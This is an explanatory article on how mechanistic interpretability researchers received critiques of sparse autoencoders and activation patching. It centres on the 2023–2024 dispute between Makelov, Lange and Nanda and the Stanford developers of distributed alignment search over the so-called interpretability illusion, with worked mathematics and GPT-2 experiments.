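# How mechanistic interpretability researchers received critiques of sparse autoencoders and activation patching

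## Activation patching, sparse autoencoders and the groups that use them

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain, step by step, how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Training, rather than an engineer, produces those steps, in the form of billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Researchers have used two tools for much of their work on language models. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which of them control the answer. A sparse autoencoder breaks internal values down into a long list of candidate concepts. Since 2023, both tools have drawn a series of technical critiques, some from the laboratories that promoted them and some from universities and independent researchers.

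### What there is to look at inside a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a tool for teaching these methods to beginners, gives the example of a Llama model that splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers, and revises that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, make up the residual stream, the model's running state for that token.

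Each layer adds to the stream through attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP processes each position separately using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

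### Activation patching

Researchers use activation patching to find where a model keeps a fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the procedure as three runs. In the first, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, it reads "The Colosseum is in" and answers "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces one activation with its stored Eiffel Tower counterpart. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. In the example that Lincroft and colleagues use, replacing the single vector at layer 20 for the token "Tower" is enough. Repeating the third run for every layer and position shows where the information is at each stage.

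Most results fall somewhere between the two answers, so researchers need a scale. A common one starts from the logit difference, $LD = \text{logit(Paris)} - \text{logit(Rome)}$, and asks how much of the gap the patch closes:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}{LD_{\text{Eiffel}} - LD_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

A value of zero means the patch had no effect, and a value of one means it fully restored "Paris". Researchers still use the method routinely. For example, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses a fraction of the same form to study how models count letters in words. Patching also goes by other names, including causal tracing and interchange intervention, which makes the literature look more divided than it is.

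Activation patching gives researchers more control than cruder methods such as setting an activation to zero, which breaks whatever depended on it. An activation in the middle of "The Colosseum is in" carries several pieces of information, including that the sentence is in English, that it concerns a landmark, and that it asks for a location. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, show how the choice of prompts isolates one of these. Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, while swapping in activations from an Italian version of the original sentence changes only the language. However, a patching result covers only the difference between the two prompts.

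The result also depends on the direction of the copy. Suppose component C works only when A and B both send it the right signal. Copying A's activation from a bad run into a good one ruins the answer, but copying it from a good run into a bad one changes nothing, because B is still wrong. A researcher who ran only the second test would wrongly rule out A.

Zhang and Nanda reran earlier experiments and found that smaller choices matter too. One influential line of work had spoiled the prompt by adding random noise to the subject's tokens instead of swapping in another landmark. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, noise produced a peak effect two to five times as high as swapping did. That peak had seemed to show where the model recalls facts, but it was not prominent with swapping. They suspected that the noise pushed the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text.

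A finer version replaces only part of an activation. In subspace patching the researcher picks a direction $v$ (a vector of length one) and transfers only the amount of the activation that lies along it:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + (v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{target}})\,v$$

Here $h_{\text{source}}$ comes from the Eiffel Tower run and $h_{\text{target}}$ from the Colosseum run. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns $v$ by gradient descent, the same procedure that trains neural networks, so that patching along $v$ changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Researchers usually score the result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer.

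### Concepts as directions

Patching along a direction makes sense only if directions correspond to concepts. Studying neurons one at a time, the obvious alternative, has mostly gone badly. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suggest superposition as the cause. A network can hold more concepts than it has neurons if it gives each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. These directions overlap and interfere a little, which does limited harm as long as only a few concepts are present at once.

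Linear probes and steering both use this picture directly and take little compute. A linear probe is a classifier that computes $w \cdot x + b$ from an activation $x$ and predicts that a property is present when the result is above zero. The researcher fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests, so a probe detects only properties that someone has labelled. In steering, the researcher instead changes the activations by adding a multiple of some direction, $x \to x + \alpha d$, while the model generates text, and observes how the text changes.

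### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without labels. It is a small network of its own, trained on a large store of activations from the model under study. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write it as an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x}(f) = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

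The encoder turns an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers into a much longer list $f(x)$, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of that list to zero. Each entry is called a latent. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one fixed direction per latent, each scaled by how active the latent is. Earlier papers called latents "features", a word they also used for the model's own concepts. Lieberum and colleagues prefer "latents" because researchers still need to show whether latents match those concepts.

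Training pulls the autoencoder two ways:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f)$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity among the latents. In Anthropic's versions, $S$ is based on the sum of the latents' values, while in *Gemma Scope* it is the number that are not zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest latents, a design called TopK. With a high $\lambda$, few latents are active and each is easier to interpret, but the reconstruction is less accurate. With a low $\lambda$, the reconstruction is accurate, but too many latents are active for anyone to follow. Even an autoencoder that achieves both sparsity and accuracy may explain nothing, because one of unlimited width could give every input its own latent and reconstruct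 everything perfectly, as Gao and colleagues point out.

The measured loss depends heavily on the metric. When Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 with activations reconstructed by their largest autoencoder, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on an older metric, where setting the activations to zero counts as 0%.

Nobody can interpret millions of latents by hand, so researchers have a language model read passages on which a latent is active and write a short description of it. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual tests of these descriptions. In simulation, a model uses the description to predict how active the latent will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.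 In detection, the model judges which passages contain tokens that activate the latent. In fuzzing, particular tokens are marked, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the latent.

Such scores can be high even when a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" scores well for this unit, even though it would also predict activity on every other "stop". In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues wrote in the paper that released hundreds of autoencoders that there was no agreed measure of a good one.

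Two kinds of check don't rely on the scores. The first, a random baseline, repeats the analysis on a network with random weights or with a random autoencoder. If the results are similar, the original results owe little to training. Bricken and colleagues ran one such control on their small model in 2023. The second compares the tool with simpler methods on a practical job, called a downstream task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, chose detecting harmful intent in users' prompts.

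### How sparse autoencoders became the favourite

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023. They studied a very simple language model, with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, by training autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on eight billion activation samples. After examining one set of 4,096 latents closely, they argued that the typical latent was interpretable and that several corresponded to no single neuron. They also acknowledged that they had looked for a simple metric of whether an autoencoder was working and had not found a satisfactory one.

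Researchers did not yet know whether these results would hold in models that people used. By April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had listed scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models as one of its two main goals. In May, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) described autoencoders with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial product. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The share of latents that never activated grew with autoencoder size, reaching 65% in the largest over a sample of ten million tokens.

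The latents made a stronger impression than these figures. One was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and on pictures of it, though the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Another was active on bugs in code. When the team raised its value on correct code, Claude invented an error message, and when they lowered it on faulty code, Claude predicted the output of a working program. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports that forcing the bridge latent to ten times its highest normal value led Claude to identify itself as the bridge.

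Anthropic put that last version online for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if asked how to spend ten dollars, it would suggest driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When the programmer and blogger Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, its first idea was "Golden Gate". In his own *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), Willison called it "absurdly fun and weird". Anthropic described the modification as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations and took it as a sign that the company was beginning to understand how such models work.

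The demonstration proved only that this one direction had a strong and recognisable effect on what Claude wrote. The researchers had picked the bridge latent because its meaning was plain, and they said it was not representative of the typical latent. To assess typical latents, they compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, and the latents scored as clearly more interpretable. The demonstration also could not show whether a method that used less compute would have found the direction equally well.

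In June 2024 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an autoencoder for GPT-4 with 16 million latents, only 7% of them dead. They published their code and a full set of autoencoders for the small, open GPT-2. Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* in August, with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million latents, covering every layer of two open models and parts of a third. Training them took more than a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The stated purpose was to give researchers outside industry autoencoders they could not afford to train themselves, and Lieberum and colleagues listed "red-teaming" the approach, or trying to break it, among the open problems. A successor suite followed in 2025. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), it covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters and includes transcoders, which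 are related to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a component computes instead of rebuilding its values.

By then much of the field was working on one idea, and Christopher Potts of Stanford thought it had converged too early. Some of the people doing the work were also uneasy. Lewis Smith of the Google DeepMind team wrote in a personal capacity that finding linear features had become "the dominant paradigm" and that researchers should be clear about the bet they were making.

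### The hope of a complete list

Part of the appeal was an idea about safety. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) wanted a way to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate. Testing behaviour cannot give that confidence, because no test covers every situation. But if researchers could list every concept a model uses, they could start to make statements about all of them, including that some kind of mechanism is absent. The plan later became known as "enumerative safety".

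In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) sees good evidence that models represent many concepts as directions. A complete catalogue of a model's features depends on a stronger and far more speculative assumption, that everything in the model consists of such directions, each with a meaning a person can grasp in isolation. Smith's counterexample is a program's loop counter, which does a definite job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. Someone who looked only at what makes it change would struggle to say what it was for.

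Anthropic's own figures suggest that a list with one latent per concept might have to be very long. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the 34-million-latent autoencoder had latents for only about 60% of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* estimates that an autoencoder would need roughly a billion working latents to include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. An autoencoder without a latent for a particular borough may still represent it through a combination of broader latents, but then the list no longer has one entry per concept.

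Researchers wanted different things from sparse autoencoders, so the same negative result could end one researcher's programme and leave another's largely unchanged. In 2025 Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, described the first hopes for the method as "very ambitious". Researchers hoped it would find unknown concepts, represent them crisply and ideally decompose the model completely. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who copied the exchange to the web forum LessWrong, replied that he had always treated sparse autoencoders as a fancy form of clustering, loosely tied to the model's mechanisms, and that people counting on completeness "probably do have a big update to make".

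### Who does this work, and how to tell whether they listened

Anthropic's team, whose best-known member is Chris Olah, publishes mainly on its own website. Google DeepMind's team includes Nanda, Smith, Lieberum and Rajamanoharan. At OpenAI, a group called Superalignment Interpretability built the GPT-4 autoencoder. Goodfire is an interpretability company. MATS is a mentoring programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, many of them at the laboratories.

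At Stanford, Potts, Atticus Geiger and their colleagues developed interchange interventions and DAS from causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a correct description of a complicated network. They test explanations by intervening on the network, so they do not yet consider a list of plausible-looking latents an explanation. Heap and colleagues, who argued for random baselines, are at the University of Bristol.

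Researchers move between these groups, so it is hard to say who counts as an insider. Fred Zhang was at Berkeley and did the 2023 patching study as an intern at Google. His co-author Nanda was listed on it as an independent researcher, but was giving Google DeepMind as his affiliation by the following August. Hoagy Cunningham worked on sparse autoencoders at MATS in 2023, as another participant recalled in the discussion under Marks's exchange. *Towards Monosemanticity* acknowledged Cunningham's manuscript as independent work on the same idea, and by May 2024 Cunningham had co-written Anthropic's next paper.

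Cunningham was building the tool, and criticism of it might be received differently. Four signs can show how a critique was received. The easiest to find is a reply, such as a paper, post or comment that concedes or disputes the argument. A change of practice, such as adding a random baseline or dropping a method, is stronger evidence, although teams change course for several reasons at once and do not always name them. The third sign is credit, which includes citation, acceptance at a conference and acknowledgement by the people criticised. Employment is the hardest to interpret, because a laboratory that hires a critic may value the criticism or only the person's engineering skill.

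## The dispute over subspace patching, 2023 to 2024

One of the earliest critiques concerned distributed alignment search (DAS), the Stanford method that learns which direction in a model's activations to patch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching along a learned direction can make a model answer as though its input had changed in some respect, even when the model does not keep the relevant information in that direction. The patch may instead work through a route that the model never uses on its own. They called this effect an interpretability illusion. In January 2024 the Stanford group replied that the effect was real but that "illusion" was the wrong word for it.

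Aleksandar Makelov and Georg Lange did the work at MATS in the summer of 2023. Neel Nanda supervised them and supplied the original idea.

### A direction made of two unrelated parts

Subspace patching shifts the activation $h_{\text{target}}$ along a direction $v$ until it matches $h_{\text{source}}$ in that direction. For the patch to change the answer as intended, $v$ needs two properties. It has to take different values in the two runs, since otherwise there is no gap to close and nothing moves. It also has to affect the output, since otherwise the move makes no difference. A direction that the model really uses to carry the information has both. But adding together two directions that have one property each also gives a direction with both:

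$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

The disconnected direction differs between the runs, but no later part of the model reads it. The dormant direction could push the output the right way, but its value is about the same in both runs. The dormant part therefore adds almost nothing to the gap between the runs, and the disconnected part alone decides how far the activation moves. The move itself goes along the whole of $v$, including the dormant half. Later layers ignore the disconnected half, so the change that reaches them is

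$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(v_{\text{disconnected}} \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\big)\,v_{\text{dormant}}$$

The patch turns a difference that doesn't affect the model's output into one that does. Patching along either part alone would have almost no effect. Makelov and colleagues also proved that, under these assumptions, an equal mixture of the two parts has the strongest effect. This matters for DAS because it searches for the direction with the strongest effect.

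### A network with three hidden units

The smallest example is a network that copies its input. It multiplies the input $x$ by the weights $(1, 1, 0)$ to get three hidden values, then combines those with the weights $(1, 0, 2)$ to get the output. (The paper lists the same three units in a different order.) The hidden values are always $(x, x, 0)$, so the output is $1 \cdot x + 0 \cdot x + 2 \cdot 0 = x$. The output comes entirely from the first unit. The second unit also holds $x$, but it is disconnected because its output weight is zero. The third is dormant. It would affect the output strongly if it were active, but its value is always zero.

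Suppose the target input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are $(1, 1, 0)$ and $(5, 5, 0)$. Patching the first unit gives $(5, 1, 0)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching instead along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the mixture of the second and third units, adds $(0, 2, 2)$ to the target's values. This gives $(1, 3, 2)$ and an output of $1 + 0 + 4 = 5$.

The two patches have the same effect on the output for every pair of inputs. But in the second case, the first unit, which carries $x$ to the output in every normal run, still holds 1. The new answer comes from the third unit, which now holds 2, a value no input could have given it.

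Language models have plenty of room for such mixtures in their MLP layers. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP layer expands the 768 numbers of the residual stream into 3,072 neurons, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ then reduces them to 768 again. This step discards at least three quarters of the neuron dimensions, which form the null space of $W_{\text{out}}$, the directions that it maps to zero. The directions at right angles to the null space form the row space, and these affect the output.

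Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that almost any MLP between two communicating components should contain an illusory direction. When one component writes information to the residual stream and another reads it several layers later, every MLP in between also receives that information. Some of it will probably end up in the MLP's null space, where it is disconnected. $W_{\text{out}}$ can also write in practically any direction of the stream, so some pattern of neuron activations would produce exactly the signal that the later component reads. If the MLP has no part in the task, that pattern is dormant. The researchers supported these steps with measurements on GPT-2 Small but did not claim to have proved the whole argument.

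### The test on GPT-2 Small

Their main experiment used unfinished sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. This task is called indirect object identification. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, had already traced how GPT-2 Small does it, down to individual attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use that signal to attend to the other name and copy it. The layer-8 MLP lies between the two groups, and Wang and colleagues found that it contributed little.

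Position has only two possible values, first or second, so a single direction could plausibly represent it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for such a direction at the last token, both in the neurons of the layer-8 MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. A successful patch would make the model output "John". They trained the directions on two sentence templates and tested them on a third with new names, objects and places, so success could not come from memorising particular words.

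They measured success mainly by the fractional logit difference decrease, or FLDD. Let $LD$ be the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one, which averages about 3.3 to 3.5 without a patch. Then

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{LD_{\text{patched}}}{LD_{\text{unpatched}}}$$

At 0% the patch has changed nothing, and at 100% the model no longer favors either name. Above 100% it favors the wrong name, and below 0% it favors the right one more strongly than before the patch. A caption in the later ICLR conference version describes the scale the other way round, but the formula in the text and the results fit only the scale described here. The second measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patches that make the model favor the wrong name over the right one.

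| What the patch replaces | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Null-space part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Row-space part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
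| Null-space part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Replacing the values along one direction in the MLP removed nearly half of the model's preference for the correct name, which is odd because replacing every neuron in the MLP slightly increased that preference. Later layers cannot read the null-space part of the direction, so it has no effect by itself, but removing it reduced the patch's effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. This is the expected result if the direction combines a disconnected part with a dormant one. By a rough independent estimate, which assumes that the output responds in proportion to the patch, about five sixths of the difference that the patch transferred came from the null-space part.

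The MLP's output showed the same pattern. It hardly differed between the two name orders before the patch, but differed strongly in the opposite direction afterwards.

The residual-stream direction held up much better. Later components together read the whole stream, so it has no strict null space, and Makelov, Lange and Nanda instead used the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot read. Removing that part lowered FLDD only from 140.7% to 127.5%, although the fall in interchange accuracy, from 74.8% to 63.1%, is less clearly negligible. As further support, the direction closely resembled the one that most changes the name-copying heads' attention, which they had computed separately (a cosine similarity of 0.78, against about 0.03 for random directions). Only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote name-order information to this direction.

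Learning more directions at once did not solve the problem. With 100 directions in the MLP, FLDD rose to 62% and interchange accuracy to 13%. The team then split each direction into its null-space and row-space parts and patched all 200. Although these spanned the original 100 directions, FLDD fell to 17%, because the null-space parts could no longer change the row-space parts. The same split in the residual stream left the effect about as strong as before.

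So DAS had found one direction that passed independent checks and one that did not, and the success of the patch could not show which was which. Makelov and colleagues advised researchers to search in the residual stream, where everything at a token position must pass through the patched values, and to check what a direction does inside the model as well as how it affects the answer. When a reader on LessWrong asked whether the latents of sparse autoencoders would be safer to patch than neurons, the reply was that the illusion is most worrying when a method can learn any direction, and less likely when it picks from a fixed list.

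### A layer with random weights

The case against the MLP direction depended partly on the earlier finding that the layer-8 MLP has little to do with the task. To avoid relying on that finding, the team built a second MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as those of the real one. They ran it alongside the real MLP, because replacing the real one might have made the model produce nonsense. They then trained DAS on the random MLP's neurons and added to the real MLP's output only the difference that the patch made.

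DAS found a direction in the random layer that reduced the model's preference for the right name more than the direction in the real layer had. Makelov, Lange and Nanda concluded that such a direction depends less on the layer's contents than on the layer's position in the network.

This random baseline is unusual because only one layer was random. The rest of GPT-2 was trained as usual, and its attention heads still passed real information about name order into the random layer. The test therefore shows that DAS can find a direction in the MLP even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task, but it does not show that DAS can produce a result from noise. This weakens the natural interpretation of a successful patch, that training put the information there for a purpose.

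### Why editing a fact does not locate it

The same mechanism helped explain a puzzle about editing facts in language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues had introduced a method called ROME in 2022, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of activation patching to find the layers where a model recalls a fact, then changed the fact by altering $W_{\text{out}}$ in one MLP:

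$$W_{\text{out}}' = W_{\text{out}} + a\,b^{\top}$$

The added matrix is the product of two vectors, which makes this a rank-one edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues found that such edits also worked in layers where the fact was supposedly not stored. This cast doubt on the seemingly reasonable assumption that the edit worked because the fact was stored in the edited layer.

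Makelov, Lange and Nanda first showed that illusory patches can change the facts a model gives. They used DAS to learn a direction in each layer's MLP in GPT-2 XL for each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Patching along these directions often made the model give the other fact's answer. Patching only the row-space part of the direction, or the entire MLP activation, had almost no such effect.

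They then proved that each of these patches has a matching rank-one edit. Let $u_A$ be the MLP's activation at the end of "Eiffel Tower" and $u_B$ its activation at the end of "Colosseum". A patch along $v$ changes the layer's output at that token by

$$a = \big((u_B - u_A) \cdot v\big)\,W_{\text{out}}\,v$$

An edit with this $a$ and any $b$ for which $b \cdot u_A = 1$ changes the output at that token by exactly the same amount. The edit is permanent and applies to every other token too, but in tests this made a negligible difference to the answers. So wherever an illusory patch exists, a working edit does too, whether or not the layer stores the fact.

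The link also held approximately in reverse. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening along a single direction. These imitations depended on the direction's component in the null space. Without it, the probability of the new answer rose by less than a thousandth of the maximum possible increase.

They did not count it as a fault that ROME may open a dormant route, since an edit is supposed to change the model. They thought the mistake was to infer from a successful edit that the fact was stored in the edited layer. They credited Hase and colleagues with already observing that a successful edit does not show this, and offered the dormant route as the explanation.

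### The reply from Stanford

The developers of DAS replied within about two months. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accepted much of the mathematics and agreed that the effect would be common in MLP layers, but objected to calling it an illusion. They wrote that the disputed directions "are simply facts about how networks work" and that a good method ought to find them.

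Their main argument was geometrical. A network's inputs determine the directions in which its activations vary, and those directions can lie partly in the null space of the next matrix. A test that removes the null-space part of a direction can therefore weaken even a good direction, and could reject directions that everyone accepts.

They also redescribed the three-unit network. Its second and third units can equally well be measured along two other axes, their sum and their difference. Measured that way, the network computes

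$$y = x + x - x$$

The first $x$ comes from the first unit, and the other two terms come from the new axes and cancel in every normal run. The illusory patch replaces one of the cancelling terms, which gives $x + x' - x = x'$. On this description, the network already contains more than one copy of its input and DAS has found one of them, so the patch has not fabricated anything.

Makelov and colleagues had already discussed this possibility and admitted that it is hard to define the "true" explanation needed to call another one illusory. They preferred to say that the layer-8 MLP does nothing for the task, rather than that it contains two strong signals that cancel almost perfectly, because a random MLP had given the same result and such exact cancellation seemed unlikely to be common. Their argument also implied that every MLP between the writing heads and the reading heads would contain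 such a pair of signals, while most known circuits involve only a few components.

This defence assumes that attention heads and MLP layers are separate units, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda acknowledged. In the three-unit network, no set of axes is better than another, but in GPT-2, an axis on which the illusory direction looked natural would have to mix the outputs of attention heads with the neurons of an MLP. The heads and the MLPs seem to do different kinds of work, which is a good reason to treat them separately.

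### Checking the reply's calculation

The reply's most damaging claim was that the critics' own test rejects the correct direction in the three-unit network. Wu and colleagues supported it with a calculation. In the coordinates used above, the correct direction is the first unit, $(1, 0, 0)$. The output weights are $(1, 0, 2)$, so the row space is the line through that vector, and the correct direction splits into

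$$(1, 0, 0) = \underbrace{(0.2,\ 0,\ 0.4)}_{\text{row space}} + \underbrace{(0.8,\ 0,\ -0.4)}_{\text{null space}}$$

They then patched along the row-space part alone, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two runs differ by $(4, 4, 0)$, and the dot product of that difference with $(0.2, 0, 0.4)$ is 0.8. The patch adds 0.8 times $(0.2, 0, 0.4)$, or $(0.16, 0, 0.32)$. The output rises by $0.16 + 0.64 = 0.8$, from 1 to 1.8. Patching the whole direction raises it to 5, so patching only the row-space part loses four fifths of the effect and makes the correct direction look like an illusion.

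An independent check using only the patching formula gives a different result. The formula is for vectors of length one, but $(0.2, 0, 0.4)$ has a length of about 0.45, so it picks up too little of the difference and then adds too little back. Scaled to length one, the vector becomes $(0.447, 0, 0.894)$. Its dot product with the difference is 1.79, so the patch adds $(0.8, 0, 1.6)$ and the output is $1 + 0.8 + 3.2 = 5$, which means that patching along the correct direction loses nothing.

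The evidence suggests that the critics used the unit-length version. Makelov and colleagues define patching for unit vectors, and they describe the test as patching along the subspace spanned by the row-space part. That subspace does not depend on the vector's length. A footnote in the reply confirms that the critics' code scales both parts to length one. It adds that scaling makes the supposed illusion even larger, which is wrong for this example. The claim may have come from putting the scaled parts into a formula that the reply derived for unscaled ones. That would give a loss of 8, although the whole patch moves the output by only 4.

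The correction helps the critics less than it might seem to. The same sums for the illusory direction, $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, come out as follows:

| Output after patching from 5 into 1 | Whole direction | Row-space part, unscaled | Row-space part, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct direction | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| Illusory direction | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Both directions pass the test when their row-space parts are scaled to unit length. The row space here is a single line, so every direction with a nonzero row-space part has the same one after scaling. Without scaling, both directions fail, and the correct one does worse. Neither version of the test can tell the two directions apart in this network, so the network is a poor place to try out a test for the effect, though it illustrates well how the effect arises.

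GPT-2 Small is a fairer test because the row space of its MLP has 768 dimensions. The row-space part of a learned direction is therefore one of many possible directions, and it can fail at unit length. The MLP direction failed, falling from 46.7% to 13.5%, while the residual-stream direction mostly passed its version of the test. The critics used vectors of length one, so shortening cannot explain the fall, and the reply's counterexample does not apply to the main experiment. The reply's broader warning, that a large null-space part does not by itself show that a direction is illusory, is still sound.

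### Whether 4.2% is a finding

Wu and colleagues also argued that the critics had found nothing to explain. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, on a task that GPT-2 gets right more than 90% of the time. Wu and colleagues said that their own studies routinely gave much higher values, including about 85% on a reasoning task in a larger model, and they read a score of 4% as "a failure to find any relevant structure". When they repeated the experiment, they got almost the same figures, 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. In their view, DAS was working as it should, scoring high where the information is and low elsewhere.

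They also thought FLDD made the effect look larger than it was. If a patch lowers the model's probability for the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, FLDD is about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed.

The example is correct, but GPT-2 was not close to such a tie. Its logit difference of 3.5 means that it favoured the right name by about 33 to 1. Cutting that difference by 46.7% lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1, which is a large change even though the model still favours the right name.

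One reason Makelov, Lange and Nanda had given for preferring FLDD was that changing one component will seldom change the model's answer, even if that component matters, because four heads write the name-order signal and three main heads read it. Results in the reply by Wu and colleagues support this. When they trained DAS on each layer-8 head separately, every head scored 0%, while the layer's combined attention output scored 48%. They took this to mean that the heads carry the information jointly. If a single head can score near zero and still have a real role, then 4.2% cannot by itself show that DAS found nothing in the MLP.

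A researcher who accepted only directions with high interchange accuracy would still have avoided wrongly concluding that the layer-8 MLP encodes name order. But that rule also misses components that carry only part of a signal, and researchers often use subspace patching to find such components.

The reply was strongest on the factual experiments. The critics had trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. DAS could therefore succeed by learning to produce one particular answer, which reveals little about how the model recalls facts in general. Wu and colleagues said they would not endorse such a design and that a direction should have to work on examples outside its training set. The name-order experiment had met that standard and still produced the effect, though a weaker one. The critics had also trained DAS on sentences with only two names. It overfit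 but still worked best around layer 8, so overfitting alone is not enough to make DAS succeed throughout the model.

### Real, and perhaps irrelevant

By 2026 Christopher Potts, who had signed the reply, described the disagreement in milder terms. Potts still held that the structure is mathematically real, but thought the real disagreement was over whether it matters, which Potts called a hard philosophical question. If a patch opens a pathway that no input could open, the pathway exists but may have no bearing on what the model does. Potts compared it to a person who could sing opera beautifully, but only under impossible cosmic circumstances.

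Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour can use a dormant route as well as any other, as ROME may do. But a patch that works through a dormant route would mislead someone who wants to know how the model reaches its answers on ordinary text. The critics had this second purpose in mind, and their warning is valid for it, even if "illusion" is a debatable name for the effect.

Potts recommended testing whether a learned direction works on new examples, since structure that DAS finds in random networks generally fails such a test. This guards against overfitting but helps less with the effect in GPT-2, because the MLP direction kept its influence on new names and a new template. Researchers also need evidence from inside the model in that case, such as which components write to the direction and whether it still works after its disconnected part is removed. Later proofs that sufficiently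 flexible interventions can find almost any structure in a network made the question of relevance harder to avoid.

### Atticus Geiger on both sides

The two groups were in contact throughout. Makelov, Lange and Nanda posted an early version of their argument on LessWrong in 2023 and thanked Atticus Geiger, the lead developer of DAS, for feedback and long discussions. In the full paper that November, they thanked him again, this time for help writing parts of it and for "thoughtful pushback on framing and narrative". Geiger was the second author of the January reply, which rejected their framing. He and his co-authors thanked all three critics for comments on a draft and closed by calling their contribution "extremely valuable".

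Geiger, who co-wrote the reply arguing that there was no illusion, was also a co-author of the critique in the version that ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, published in 2024. That version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, has "An Interpretability Illusion" in its title. In it, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) attribute the problem to "naïve approaches" to subspace patching and suggest that it is strongest when DAS overfits to a small dataset. Both points are close to the reply's position, though the paper does not record who proposed them. Makelov, Lange and colleagues keep the central claim that a successful patch can work through a dormant route.

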